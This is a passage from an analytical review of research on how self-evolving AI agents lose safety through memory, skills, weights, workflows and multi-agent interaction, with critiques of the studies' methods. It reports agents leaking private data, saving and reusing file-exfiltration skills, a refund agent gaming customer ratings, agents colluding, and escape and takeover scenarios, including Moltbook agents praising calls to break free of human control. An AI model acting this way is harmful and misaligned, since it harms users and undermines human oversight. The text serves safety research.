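In one such failure, an agent based on Grok 4.3 wrote itself a permanent instruction to include complete insurance identifiers in all benefits paperwork. Later, Alice asked it to tell a friend that she might be late for dinner, and to give him the full picture. The evolved agent sent him her insurance numbers, bank account number and balance, while the frozen agent handled the same request safely.

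The frozen agents' zero failure rate is much less informative than it looks. Das and colleagues started with twelve candidate safety tests per sequence and kept five that the frozen agent had passed. A program then revised each test up to five times to find a version that the evolved agent would fail and the frozen one would pass. The procedure therefore searched for the result that the headline figures report. This is a reasonable way to find out whether such failures exist, but it can't show how often they happen.

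Das and colleagues also report the results for every candidate the search produced, including the versions it rejected:

| Outcome for 3,435 pairs of attempts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evolved agent failed | 514 | 15.0% |
| Only the frozen agent failed | 242 | 7.0% |
| Both failed | 591 | 17.2% |
| Neither failed | 2,088 | 60.8% |

In total, the evolved agents failed 1,105 times (32.2%) and the frozen ones 833 times (24.3%). More than half of the evolved agents' failures were on candidates that the frozen agent also failed. The gap of about eight percentage points is far smaller than the 44-point gap in the headline comparison.

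Das and colleagues calculate that a split as uneven as 514 to 242 would almost never happen by chance. They treat the candidates as independent, although many are versions of the same prompt. But even if the effective sample were only a fifth as large, chance would still be a very unlikely explanation.

Selection is a more serious problem, because it biases this larger sample too. Suppose a frozen agent fails 30 of 100 tests, and its evolved twin also fails 30, of which 20 are the same. Self-change has fixed ten failures and introduced ten new ones, so neither agent is safer. But if we keep only the 70 tests that the frozen agent passes, the evolved agent fails 10 of them, or 14%, and the frozen agent fails none. SEABench started with this kind of selection and then revised the tests so that the evolved agent would fail more often. The rejected versions came from the same search.

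The search also affected what the agents learned, because it targeted evolution tasks that led the agent to write an update relevant to the harm being tested. Even a neutral set of safety tests would therefore have measured only how agents behave after a history likely to cause problems.

Some of the tests also depend on that history. One includes an instruction to apply the agent's "standing preference for contextual reconstruction", and another refers to Alice's "standard hiking trip coordinator", a skill that the evolved agent had written. People do refer to earlier work this way, but the frozen agent has no such preference or skill, so it may be safer only because it has nothing to apply. An agent with the raw records in its prompt would be a better comparison. In the dinner example, Alice also asked for "the specific banking details" to be sent to her friend, so people could reasonably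 disagree about whether the agent should have obeyed.

Researchers could measure the effect of the search by running it on two identical frozen agents, with one labeled "evolved". Any gap it found between them would come from chance and selection, and researchers could compare that gap with the one found between the real evolved agent and the frozen one.

SEABench is still good evidence for the weak form of the distinctiveness claim, that self-change can cause failures that a frozen twin avoids. In the dinner example, it is easy to trace the leaked numbers back to the stored instruction. But SEABench can't show whether better feedback would have prevented the failures, because the agents could see how well they had completed a task but never saw their safety scores, much as the refund agent sees its star ratings but not the company's policy.

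### Which parts and models failed most

| | Failures in 240 tests | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and skills | 134 | 55.8% |
| Instructions | 93 | 38.8% |
| Memory | 89 | 37.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 146 | 60.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 98 | 40.8% |
| GPT 5.6 Luna | 72 | 30.0% |

Changes to tools had the worst results overall, often because the agent reused a procedure it had written for one task in a setting where it didn't fit. In one case, it had written a tool that hid booking references only if the caller asked it to. But the ranking of the parts depends on the model. With memory changes, Kimi K2.5 failed 70.0% of its tests, the highest rate of any combination, while Grok 4.3 failed 18.8%, the lowest. Kimi accounts for 56 of the 89 memory failures. Without it, the failure rate for memory would be about 21%, so the totals aren't good evidence that memory is about as risky as instructions.

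Failure rates differed much less between kinds of harm. Privacy failures occurred in 40.6% of the relevant tests, and each other kind occurred in 45.0%. All these rates partly measure how easily the search found failures. Kimi K2.5 also revised the test prompts and judged the answers in every sequence, and it may have been better at finding prompts that make its own copies fail.

The safety judge seems fairly reliable. A second AI model, GPT 5.6 Sol, agreed with 93.6% of its unsafe verdicts, and the judge caught 96.7% of the answers that GPT 5.6 Sol rated unsafe. People checked 70 of the judge's verdicts and found that it had caught every unsafe answer and wrongly flagged two safe ones, which implies that 23 of its 25 flags were right. With so few flags, the true share of correct ones could be as low as about 75%. Errors at this rate wouldn't explain the gap between the agents unless they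 fell mostly on the evolved ones, and the published figures don't give separate error rates for evolved and frozen agents. Das and colleagues also give no reliability figures for the judge that decides whether an earlier update caused a failure.

Das and colleagues concede that their sequences may not be representative, and they state two other limits. Their comparison attributes a failure to self-evolution as a whole, and tracing it to one stored rule would require a twin that differs only in that rule. Because each agent could change only one part of itself, the results also don't show what happens when a new memory and a new tool interact, as they could in an assistant like OpenClaw.

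### How many tasks a fair test needs

Suppose the true failure rates in ordinary use were the ones SEABench found across all candidates, $p_E=0.322$ and $p_F=0.243$. If each agent gets its own set of tasks, the number of tasks per agent needed to detect the difference is about

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_E(1-p_E)+p_F(1-p_F)\bigr]}{(p_E-p_F)^2}\approx 500.$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning it would detect a real gap of this size four times out of five. With 100 tasks per agent, it would detect the gap about a quarter of the time. Detecting a gap half as large with 80% power would take about 1,900 tasks per agent.

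Giving both agents the same tasks makes the comparison easier, because some tasks are hard for any agent. If the two agents disagreed as often as they did in SEABench, about 270 shared tasks would be enough to compare them.

These figures assume that the tasks are independent, but five tests of one evolved agent aren't, because a single bad rule in its memory can make it fail all five. If the correlation between such tests were 0.3, the 500 tasks would have to increase to about 1,100, or 220 separately evolved agents with five tests each. SEABench has 144 evolved agents, 48 for each model. A company that evolves one refund agent and asks it a thousand questions can learn a lot about that agent, but very little about how the same update rule would change another agent.

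## What happens to safety when weights, memory, tools or workflows change

SEABench never changed a model's weights, and its rates are hard to interpret because it searched for failures. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports separate experiments on weights, memory, tools and workflow. It measured safety before and after the change for weights, memory and workflow. For tools, it measured only how often agents acted unsafely, so those figures show how safe the agents were but not whether they had become less safe.

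### Weights

Absolute-Zero is a training method in which one model both invents programming puzzles and solves them. A computer runs the code to check each answer, and the model earns rewards for correct solutions and for puzzles that it can learn from. People supply no examples. Shao and colleagues gave harmful requests to four models before and after this training. The first three columns show the share of answers that a judge rated safe, and the last shows the share of requests for malicious software that the model refused:

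| Starting model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B Base | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B Base | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Coder | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5 14B Coder | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

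Every figure fell. The smaller drops on HarmBench (400 requests) and HEx-PHI (300 requests) could be due to chance, but a drop of almost six points on SALAD-Bench's 21,000 requests could not. Refusals to write malicious software fell most, perhaps because the training rewarded the models for answering programming requests with working programs. The 7B Coder model refused 50 of 160 requests for malicious software before the training and one afterwards.

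But none of the four models was very safe to begin with. The HarmBench requests contained no tricks for getting around refusals, yet the models answered about a third of them unsafely before any self-training. Two of the four were base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in refusing. The table is therefore better evidence of how easily weak caution disappears than of what would happen to a product with careful safety training. However, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, which had been through safety training, also became less safe on a test of agent tasks after training with AgentGen, a method that trains a model on planning tasks it has generated.

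Shao and colleagues also repeated the Absolute-Zero training on the two 7B models for 200 steps and tested them every ten steps. The share of safe answers fell gradually. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, refusal rates levelled off during runs of 500 steps, so 200 steps may be too few to show where such a decline ends.

Retraining the model in SEAgent, the computer-using agent, also raised its unsafe completions, from 39.5% to 55.3%. During the retraining, a second program set the agent progressively harder tasks based on what it could already do. The rise was uneven across the ten kinds of situation in the test. Unsafe completions rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites but fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on tasks involving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. These breakdowns are rough because the test had only 140 tasks, or about 14 of each kind,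 and some of the before-and-after percentages can't have been calculated from the same number of tasks.

An agent that completes more unsafe tasks may have become less cautious, or only better at finishing tasks. In one example, a user wanted to insert a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The original agent refused and the retrained one inserted the picture, which is clearly a loss of caution. Another example is more ambiguous. The original agent reached a page that the browser marked as not secure, clicked on the input box, waited, and then reported failure. Shao and colleagues count this kind of behaviour as awareness of risk, but the agent may have been stuck. They also had GPT-4o judge what the agents were trying to do, whether or not they succeeded, and unsafe intentions rose in most categories too. Greater competence is therefore unlikely to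 explain the whole increase in unsafe completions.

### Memory

The largest drop in refusal rate came from an agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent (a different system from SEAgent) writes down strategies from its past programming work and reads them before new tasks. Shao and colleagues built it on Qwen3-Coder-480B and let it learn from 50 ordinary software problems over three rounds. They then gave the model the 160 requests for malicious software, both with and without the memory it had built up. The memory lowered its refusal rate from 99.4% to 54.4% and raised the attack success rate from 0.6% to 20.6%. For the remaining quarter of the requests, the model presumably wrote incomplete or irrelevant code.

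This is stronger evidence than the Absolute-Zero results, because the model started out refusing almost everything and the version without memory is a proper frozen baseline. But the two versions also had different prompts. The frozen one got a single sentence of instructions, while the one with memory was also told to learn from "previous successful software engineering tasks". The drop therefore combines the effects of the memories, the longer prompt and the encouragement to follow earlier successes.

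Zhao and colleagues found that a longer prompt by itself made little difference to their agents. In their main experiment, they filled the memories of agents built on seven models with experience from harmless tasks only, then gave the agents harmful tasks from three test sets. The attack success rate rose in all 21 comparisons, by between 1.8 and 14 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safest of the seven in the browser tests, it rose from 17% to 23%. These rises are smaller than SE-Agent's, but they occurred for every model on every test set, so they are unlikely to come from chance or from one badly designed agent.

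To find out why harmless experience has this effect, Zhao and colleagues read the cases in which an agent had acted safely without its memory and unsafely with it. On average across the seven models, about half of these cases in the browser tests involved general instructions for completing a task, such as which steps to take and in what order. Another 42% involved actions that were harmless in their original setting but dangerous in the new one. (A household example is lighting something.) In the remaining 9%, the agent had learned from its memory only how to format its output properly.

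That last group is much larger in the household tests, at about 26%. These agents had seemed safe because their output was too badly formed to carry out the harmful task, so their apparent loss of safety was a gain in competence. Some of the other cases may be noise, because the researchers looked only at changes from safe to unsafe. Claude's percentages for the browser tests fit 11 such changes, but its total of unsafe results rose by only five, so about six tasks probably changed from unsafe to safe.

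Still, several other results suggest that the main cause is records of carrying out tasks. An agent built on GPT-4o behaved unsafely more often when it consulted more of these records at a time, although each record was harmless. Storing successful attempts at harmful tasks caused a sustained rise in the attack success rate, while adding records of refusals held the rate down. This makes intuitive sense because an agent that stores how it completed its tasks collects many examples of acting and hardly any of declining, and it reads these examples just before it decides whether to act.

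In the household tests, the attack success rate rose sharply during the first steps and then stayed high. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety declined further.

**Harm on benign requests.** Memory can also lead an agent to do harm when nobody asks for it. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw three past successes and three past failures, then a new request. In one case, reassuring patients had worked well before, so the agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose a harmful action in more than 60% of the cases. Without the memories, no model did. Because the researchers wrote the memories themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how often agents would form such biased memories on their own.

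The refund simulation goes further because the agent built its own memory. It served simulated customers for 100 rounds, and the researchers tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that between rounds 50 and 60 it had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on, it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings.

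The logs support a convincing account of how one event can spoil an agent, but the timing is less certain. There were ten test requests, so each one moves the result by ten points, and the curve appears to come from a single simulation. Elsewhere in the paper, Shao and colleagues describe the preference for refunds as developing gradually.

The ratings, which came from another language model, are also questionable. Shao and colleagues print only one set of rater's instructions, for a salesperson selling a drone, and it requires a high score if, and only if, the salesperson lies about the product. If the rater in the refund simulation worked similarly, the agent was learning from deliberately corrupt feedback, and the result would be weak evidence about an agent whose customers rate it honestly.

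### Tools and skills

For tools, Shao and colleagues gave agents 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an archive and could write a tool to do it. It then had to unpack a second archive, which might contain a file designed to land outside the chosen folder and overwrite something important. Agents built on eight models acted unsafely on the second task in 65.5% of cases on average.

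That figure combines two kinds of failure. In 34.5% of cases, the tool the agent had written was insecure. In another 31.0%, the tool was sound but the agent used it carelessly, for example by skipping a check. Nearly half of the failures therefore didn't come from a bad tool that the agent had kept. The rest might have happened anyway, because an agent that keeps nothing would have to write new code for the second archive and could easily make the same mistake. No frozen agent was tested on the same 25 pairs, so nobody can tell how much harm came from keeping the tools. The instructions also promised the agents rewards for creating helpful tools but didn't mention security.

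One of five further examples comes closer to a failure of self-change. An agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from a customer database. It later used the tool on medical records, but the tool left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. As with the booking-reference tool in SEABench, the code worked as written, but the agent didn't notice that the new setting required more.

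The most alarming result about tools has little to do with self-evolution. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The best of six models refused 7.28% of the 371 samples, and two models refused only one sample each. However, the researchers had told the agents to rely mainly on each project's description and to treat the code as a reference. When they also told the agents to assess the project's safety, the best model's refusal rate rose to 69.0%. None of these agents had changed itself before the test, so a frozen agent with the same job would have done just as badly. Self-evolution matters only afterwards, because the agent keeps the malicious tool.

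*Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) supplied the missing comparison for skills, the saved procedures that assistants such as OpenClaw follow. In one example, a user asks a coding agent to write a script that sends private configuration files to an outside address, and to save it as the team's standard setup. Much later, someone asks only for the standard setup, and the agent sends the files out again. This requires the agent to save the unsafe procedure, find it again and follow it, and the experiment recorded each step separately.

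Each agent worked through 18 tasks, half of them malicious and half harmless, and updated its skills after every three. The researchers then deleted everything except the skills and gave the agent three new harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agent software and update rule, all with the same model, on 25 such sequences. Agents in all 21 combinations saved unsafe skills. In 19, they retrieved one of these skills during the new tasks, and in 15 they caused harm by following it, while frozen agents caused almost no harm.

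The frozen agents' record is partly a result of selection, as in SEABench, because Mao and colleagues kept only harmless tasks on which an agent without skills had behaved safely. A second comparison avoids this problem because it compares evolved agents with other evolved agents. When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm in the new tasks fell from 13.1% to 1.5%, so most of the harm started with malicious requests that the agents had carried out. Even the frozen agents completed between 44% and 65% of the malicious tasks.

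Harmless experience did little damage here, although it made all of Zhao and colleagues' agents less safe. The two experiments measured different things. Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would carry out harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues tested whether agents would do harm while carrying out harmless ones. An agent that has only done harmless tasks can become more willing to carry out harmful requests without becoming dangerous to users who make harmless ones. The refund agent shows that experience with harmless tasks can also lead an agent to do harm during harmless requests, if the feedback favours it.

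The amount of harm depended heavily on the update rule. With an update rule called EvoSkill, agents caused harm in 25% to 31% of the new tasks, whichever agent software they used. With another, SkillOpt, the main judge found no harm. SkillOpt's agents still learned something useful, since by a second judge's count they completed more of the new harmless tasks than frozen agents did. With one of the four kinds of agent software, though, the difference was only two tasks in 75. This is what we would expect if the merely-dynamic claim were true. However, with three of the four kinds of agent software, SkillOpt's agents carried out more malicious requests than the frozen ones did, which would not show up in a measure of only the harm carried into later tasks.

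In two combinations, Mao and colleagues also varied the number of malicious tasks. Harm in the new tasks was 16.0% with no malicious tasks, 35.3% after three and 41.3% after nine. Most of the increase came from the first three, so an owner who waits for a pattern of bad requests before checking an agent's skills will probably be too late.

### Workflow

AFlow is a program that searches for better ways to arrange the steps of an agent's work. Shao and colleagues started it with a workflow in which the model answers once, and let it try changes for 20 rounds. It scored each version on programming problems. In the winning version, the model answers three times and another step chooses the best answer. On the 160 requests for malicious software, the refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, and the attack success rate rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

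The new workflow looks harmless, but the step that selects an answer tends to pick the most detailed one. In one case, the task was to write a program that communicates with an attacker's server. One answer only printed a message to simulate this, while another contained working code, and the workflow selected the second. A refusal usually contains less detail than any attempt, so it will tend not to be selected.

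A rough calculation shows how much this can explain. Suppose the three answers are independent, each is a refusal with probability 0.363, and the workflow returns a refusal only if all three are refusals. The refusal rate would then be

$$0.363^3\approx 0.048,$$

or 4.8%, which is close to the 5.6% that Shao and colleagues measured. The close match is partly luck, because a model that refuses a request once is more likely to refuse it again. But it suggests that a simple preference for answers over refusals could account for most of the loss.

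An engineer who built the same workflow by hand, generating three answers and then choosing one, would have created the same problem, and freezing the system afterwards wouldn't fix it. Self-evolution's part was the search that found the workflow. That search measured only success at programming, so it couldn't detect that refusals had nearly disappeared. As with most of these results, the figures come from one model and, it seems, one run of the search.

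### What ordinary fine-tuning already does

People were accidentally making models less safe by fine-tuning them before self-evolving agents became common. Qi and colleagues reported this in 2023 in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* Later work such as *Unforgotten Safety* confirms that even harmless data can make a model less safe. A drop in safety after self-training therefore doesn't by itself show that self-training is the problem.

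Shao and colleagues argue that misevolution differs from ordinary fine-tuning because someone who fine-tunes a model chooses the data and can add safety examples, whereas a self-evolving agent produces its own data. People do have less control in the second case, but that doesn't show that data from the agent does more damage than data from people. Researchers could test this for Absolute-Zero by training the same models for just as long on programming puzzles that people wrote. The result could favour self-training, since *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* found that training on a model's own answers did less harm than training on human ones. The results on weights so far are good evidence that training on harmless tasks can erode safety, but only weak evidence that it matters who chose the tasks.

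Much the same is true of memory. A developer could write a handbook of procedures that worked well and paste it into the prompt of an agent that never changes. The handbook would also be full of examples of acting rather than refusing, so it might weaken refusals just as much. Zhao and colleagues found similar losses in the browser tests whether an agent's memory was fixed or growing, which fits this view.

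One remaining difference is that the effects of a bad event can become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. The attacks that Lin and colleagues tried on Hermes persisted through the agent's own updates. Mao and colleagues found something similar with skills. When they cleared everything except the skills, the harm came back. A developer can also save a dangerous procedure, but has to write or copy it first, and so has at least one chance to read it. In the skill experiment, the update rules automatically turned records of the agents' work into skills, so an agent could reuse a procedure that nobody had read.

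Lin and colleagues add that weight changes are irreversible because nobody can undo them as precisely as they can delete a line of text. This is true only if the owner didn't keep a copy of the old weights.

They also expect damage to compound, because an agent that has become less safe produces the experience it will learn from next. This would be the most distinctive danger, since damage from a handbook or a single round of fine-tuning doesn't compound this way. The experiments so far give limited support for it. In the skill experiment, harm rose most after the first few malicious tasks and more slowly after that, and the attack success rates of agents with growing memories mostly jumped early and then flattened. Compounding damage would more likely start slowly and then speed up, although the further decline in the longest runs leaves the possibility open.

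A direct test would use two agents with the same update rule. One would learn from its own work, as usual, and the other from the work of a frozen agent doing the same tasks, so that the second agent's decline could not affect what it learned from. If the first agent kept getting less safe after the second had levelled off, the extra loss of safety would come from the first agent learning from its own work.

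## What many interacting agents add

An agent in a group can pick up bad habits from other agents, as well as from its own work and the people it deals with. A group can also be unsafe even if every member would pass a safety test on its own and none of them changes itself.

Suppose the company splits refunds between three agents. One checks that the customer's receipt is genuine, another checks that the order qualifies for a refund, and the third pays if both approve. A customer sends a genuine receipt for one order and claims a refund on another. Both agents approve, so the third pays. No agent has the job of checking that the receipt matches the order, so this mistake would happen even if the agents never changed themselves.

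Self-change can also open a gap in checking. Say two agents both check the date of purchase on each claim. The first learns that the second catches every late claim, so it stops checking to save time. The second learns the same thing about the first and stops too. Either change is harmless by itself, and a test that pairs the changed agent with its old partner would show no problem. But if both agents change in the same week, late claims go through. To find the problem, testers would have to run the two new versions together.

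### How one agent's lesson reaches the others

Groups can also spread what a single member learns. Imagine 20 refund agents, each with a 1% chance per week of concluding that refunds earn five stars. If they learn separately, the company can expect one bad agent every five weeks or so. Now suppose that every Sunday, all of them copy the memory of the agent with the best ratings. The chance that at least one agent has learned the lesson in a given week is

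$$1-0.99^{20}\approx 0.18,$$

and that agent may well have the best ratings, in which case all 20 have the lesson by Monday.

Even if the agents don't do the copying themselves, the company can produce much the same effect through selection, by shutting down agents with low ratings and replacing them with copies of those with high ratings. Copying isn't harmful in itself, though. If the company ranked its agents by how well they followed the refund policy, copying would spread a correction just as quickly.

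Problems spread even faster through a shared memory, because a bad entry reaches every agent that reads it. But deleting the entry also helps all of those agents, whereas separate copies are harder to clean up. Gong and colleagues note that removing the source may not remove what other systems have already built on it. They also cite work in which one model passed a trait to another through training data that didn't visibly contain it. Reading everything agents share may therefore not be enough to find the problem.

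Agents can also adapt to the programs that evaluate them. Gong and colleagues warn that if a company updates an evaluator using answers the evaluator approved earlier, the evaluator's blind spots may get worse with each round. The agents and the evaluator could then agree more and more while both move away from what the company wants.

### The Alignment Tipping Process

In *Alignment Tipping Process*, Han, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested how a group of agents learns to do something that its members' training discouraged. The title refers to a shift from following the preferences agents got from training to following whatever their environment rewards. Once this shift starts, the rewards can keep it going.

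The main group experiment is a game for eight agents, all running Qwen3-8B. In each of three rounds, every agent decides whether to collude. If the number of colluders reaches a threshold, the colluders' capital grows by 20%. Otherwise, they lose 20% and the others keep what they had. After each round, all the agents receive a record of everyone's choices and the results in their prompts. Their weights don't change during the game, so they can learn only from this record.

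Before the game, the researchers trained two versions of the model not to collude, using 350 decisions from seven settings. One version used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which shows a model pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely. The other used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a kind of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt. With a threshold of four, the original model colluded 76.8% of the time, the DPO version 57.1% and the GRPO version 35.7%. The training reduced collusion at first, but at thresholds of two and four, collusion rose as the game went on. At six and eight it fell, often to almost nothing by the final round.

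Han and colleagues print one game with the GRPO version and a threshold of four. In the first round, several agents reasoned that it was safest not to join, but five of the eight joined and made money. Two of the cautious agents cited this success when they joined in the second round. Seven agents took part in that round, and all eight in the third.

A rough calculation shows why the threshold matters so much. If each agent colludes independently with probability $p$, the chance that at least $t$ of the eight do so is

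$$\sum_{j=t}^{8}\binom{8}{j}p^j(1-p)^{8-j}.$$

At the GRPO version's starting rate of 35.7%, collusion succeeds in the first round 84% of the time if the threshold is two, 31% if it is four and 3% if it is six. The real agents know the threshold, so their starting rates probably vary with it. The agents in this calculation are identical in all three cases and would get the same score on an individual test, but the threshold changes how likely their first attempt at collusion is to succeed, and they then learn from the result.

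This is good evidence for the merely-dynamic claim. All the agents had the same update rule and kept a similar record, yet some groups drifted away from their training and others moved back towards it, depending on the feedback. The size of the reward mattered less. Han and colleagues varied the gain from successful collusion between a quarter and four times the loss from failure. At a threshold of six, the original model colluded more over time only when the gain was four times the loss.

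The experiment is much weaker evidence about safety, because the "collusion" was often harmless. In the sample instructions, each agent has a million dollars and chooses between "invest" and "keep money". If enough agents invest in a shared pool, everyone gains. The agents' instructions are to maximise their capital, and nothing in them forbids investing. An agent that learns to invest is therefore following its instructions, despite a bias the researchers had trained into it. A few successes might do much less to overcome a well-trained refusal to steal.

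The sample also seems small. The three starting rates match 43, 32 and 20 out of 56, the number of decisions eight agents make in one round of seven games.

In another test, eight agents bargained for six rounds over a number, such as a city's limit on noise at night. Some represented business owners who wanted a higher limit, and the rest represented residents who wanted a lower one. Han and colleagues counted a violation whenever an agent didn't propose moving the number in its own side's favor. Violations were much more common when one agent faced seven opponents than when the sides were closer in size. They also became more common over the rounds for the original Qwen3-4B-Thinking model and for GPT-4.1-mini.

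But a resident who accepts the current noise limit to reach a deal counts as a violator here, though most people would call that a compromise. The DPO version of the Qwen model also kept violations low throughout, which fits poorly with Han and colleagues' conclusion that current alignment methods offer only limited protection.

A similar drift appeared in agents that worked alone, so it can happen without imitation. These agents solved mathematics problems and could either write code, which cost more, or just reason. After practising on easy problems, where code was unnecessary, they used it less on hard ones. A GRPO version trained to use code did so on 57.3% of hard problems at first but only 17.2% after five rounds, and its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 45.2%. This is a loss of competence, though it could become a safety problem if the skipped step were a safety check.

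### How far an unsafe skill can spread

Whether a bad habit takes over a group depends on how many other agents each agent passes it to. Suppose an agent has saved an unsafe skill, such as a script that sends private files to an outside address. It offers the skill to four other agents, each of which adopts it with probability 0.3. Every agent that adopts it then offers it to four more. The average number of successors is

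$$R=4\times 0.3=1.2.$$

Epidemiologists use the same kind of number for how many people each infected person infects. By the tenth step, the average number of new adopters per step has grown about sixfold ($1.2^{10}\approx 6.2$), and about 32 agents have the skill.

Now suppose a check stops half of these adoptions. $R$ falls to 0.6, and the expected number of new adopters at the tenth step is $0.6^{10}\approx 0.006$. On average, the skill reaches only 2.5 agents altogether, including the first. Any skill with an $R$ below 1 eventually dies out, so the check doesn't have to be very good. It needs to stop a share of adoptions greater than

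$$1-\frac{1}{R},$$

which is about 17% here. But if agents adopted the skill 90% of the time, $R$ would be 3.6 and the check would have to stop more than 72% of adoptions.

Chance makes individual skills differ widely from these averages. Even with no check, 57% of such skills have stopped spreading by the tenth step, while the rest gain about 14 new adopters in that step alone. A company that sees one unsafe skill disappear has learned little about whether the next one will.

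The calculation assumes that the check has a one-half chance of stopping each adoption, regardless of what happened before. But if every agent runs the same check, it may stop the same half of all unsafe skills every time and miss the rest. The skills it misses would then spread as if there were no check. A company could test for this by planting several harmless, marked skills among its agents and counting how many agents adopt each one.

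Frozen agents could still pass a harmful message around during a session and act on it, but the spread would end with their sessions.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In *Evolvable AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels take the comparison with biology much further. They define evolvable AI as systems whose parts, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution, and distinguish two ways this could happen.

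In the breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control which systems get copied, much as farmers do with cattle. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example because its benchmark and its way of picking parents are fixed. In the ecosystem scenario, nobody sets the goal. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* explains that variants succeed in this scenario by spreading, persisting, stealing resources or evading constraints. It adds that developers, benchmarks and test environments still shape most of today's evolutionary AI systems, which puts them closer to the breeder scenario.

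Müller and colleagues argue that in the ecosystem scenario, selfish copying reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. In Thomas Ray's program Tierra, a well-known example, small programs copied themselves with occasional errors and competed for memory and processor time. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, selection favoured only fast self-copying. The programs got shorter, because short programs take less time to copy, and some began running their neighbours' copying code. Ray had stopped programs from writing outside their own memory, but they could still run code stored there.

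*Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* reports that parasitic programs in Tierra soon had parasites of their own, and that other programs evolved immunity and cooperation. Tierra shows that harmful behaviour can evolve alongside cooperation, without any intelligence or ill intent, if selection rewards only copying. It doesn't show that present AI systems operate under such conditions.

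People have bred animals for thousands of years without losing control of them, but the breeder scenario may be less safe than this record suggests. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a statement from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, farmers mostly select for traits that don't help an animal escape, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, which could help a system deceive people and escape their control.

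Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by how they behave, so rare catastrophic failures are easy to miss. To be 95% confident that a failure occurs less than once in 10,000 tasks, a developer needs about 30,000 independent tests without a failure, and would have to repeat them for every new version.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects that Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close AI is to the dangerous kind of evolution. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) summarises an argument by Boudry and Simon Friederich that selection resembles natural selection less when people with foresight direct more of it. They say people can choose docile and obedient systems, as they did with dogs, and that even a ruthless market needn't favour selfish ones. But they agree that systems which reproduced without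 supervision and competed with each other could be a grave danger.

On this view, the refund agents would count as domesticated if people chose which ones to keep. But if people choose based on customers' ratings, the company is breeding agents that give money away. How safe domestication is therefore depends on the criterion people use. A better criterion would fix this problem, but it wouldn't help if the agents had gone feral.

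In their reply, Müller and colleagues point out that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have done so without permission by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They acknowledge that this is "not yet a consequence of evolution", but say it could lead to the ecosystem scenario. They also appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to delay measures against irreversible harm. That principle may justify acting early, but it isn't evidence that the ecosystem scenario is near.

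Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, offer a more practical way to judge how close a system is. They list five properties to assess:

- whether the system can create new copies or instances on its own
- whether prompts, memories, tools, code or other changes persist and pass to later versions
- whether something produces variation, such as rewriting or fine-tuning
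- whether some variants do better than others, for example on benchmarks or in the market
- whether the system has access to the outside world, such as a browser or cloud computers

A group of assistants that share skills could have all five, even if no assistant ever copies its own model. The skills would persist, the assistants would rewrite them, and the most popular ones would spread. The skills would then evolve, and a company that watched only for models copying themselves would miss it.

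The institute also claims that any imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for traits that help systems escape it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. The spreading example suggests that this is partly right. A check that stops only half of adoptions still ends the spread of every skill that stays the same. But suppose that one adopted copy in 100 is a rewritten version that always passes the check. Each unsafe skill produces 1.5 further copies on average before it dies out, so about 1.5% of skills produce such a version. About 40% of those versions then keep spreading indefinitely, which means that roughly six out of 1,000 unsafe skills would escape.

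A company that sees five unsafe skills a year could accept those odds for a long time, but a public registry that receives thousands would have to keep updating its check.

### What happened on Moltbook

In *The Devil Behind Moltbook*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for further support for the self-evolution trilemma on Moltbook, where AI agents post and reply to each other.

Some of the examples show agents agreeing too easily. One agent invented a religion called Crustafarianism, and others announced that they had joined and started writing doctrine for it. Another agent posted a call for AI systems to free themselves from human control, and agents replied with praise and invited others to join the cause. In a thread about a plan to destroy human civilisation, agents added details, and some justified this by calling it academic or hypothetical.

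Wang and colleagues also describe communication breaking down. When an account urged AI systems to go on strike, one agent repeatedly gave the same irrelevant compliment about "insightful architecture". Elsewhere, an agent proposed replacing English with a language built from 256 logical symbols, and others suggested ways to improve and use it.

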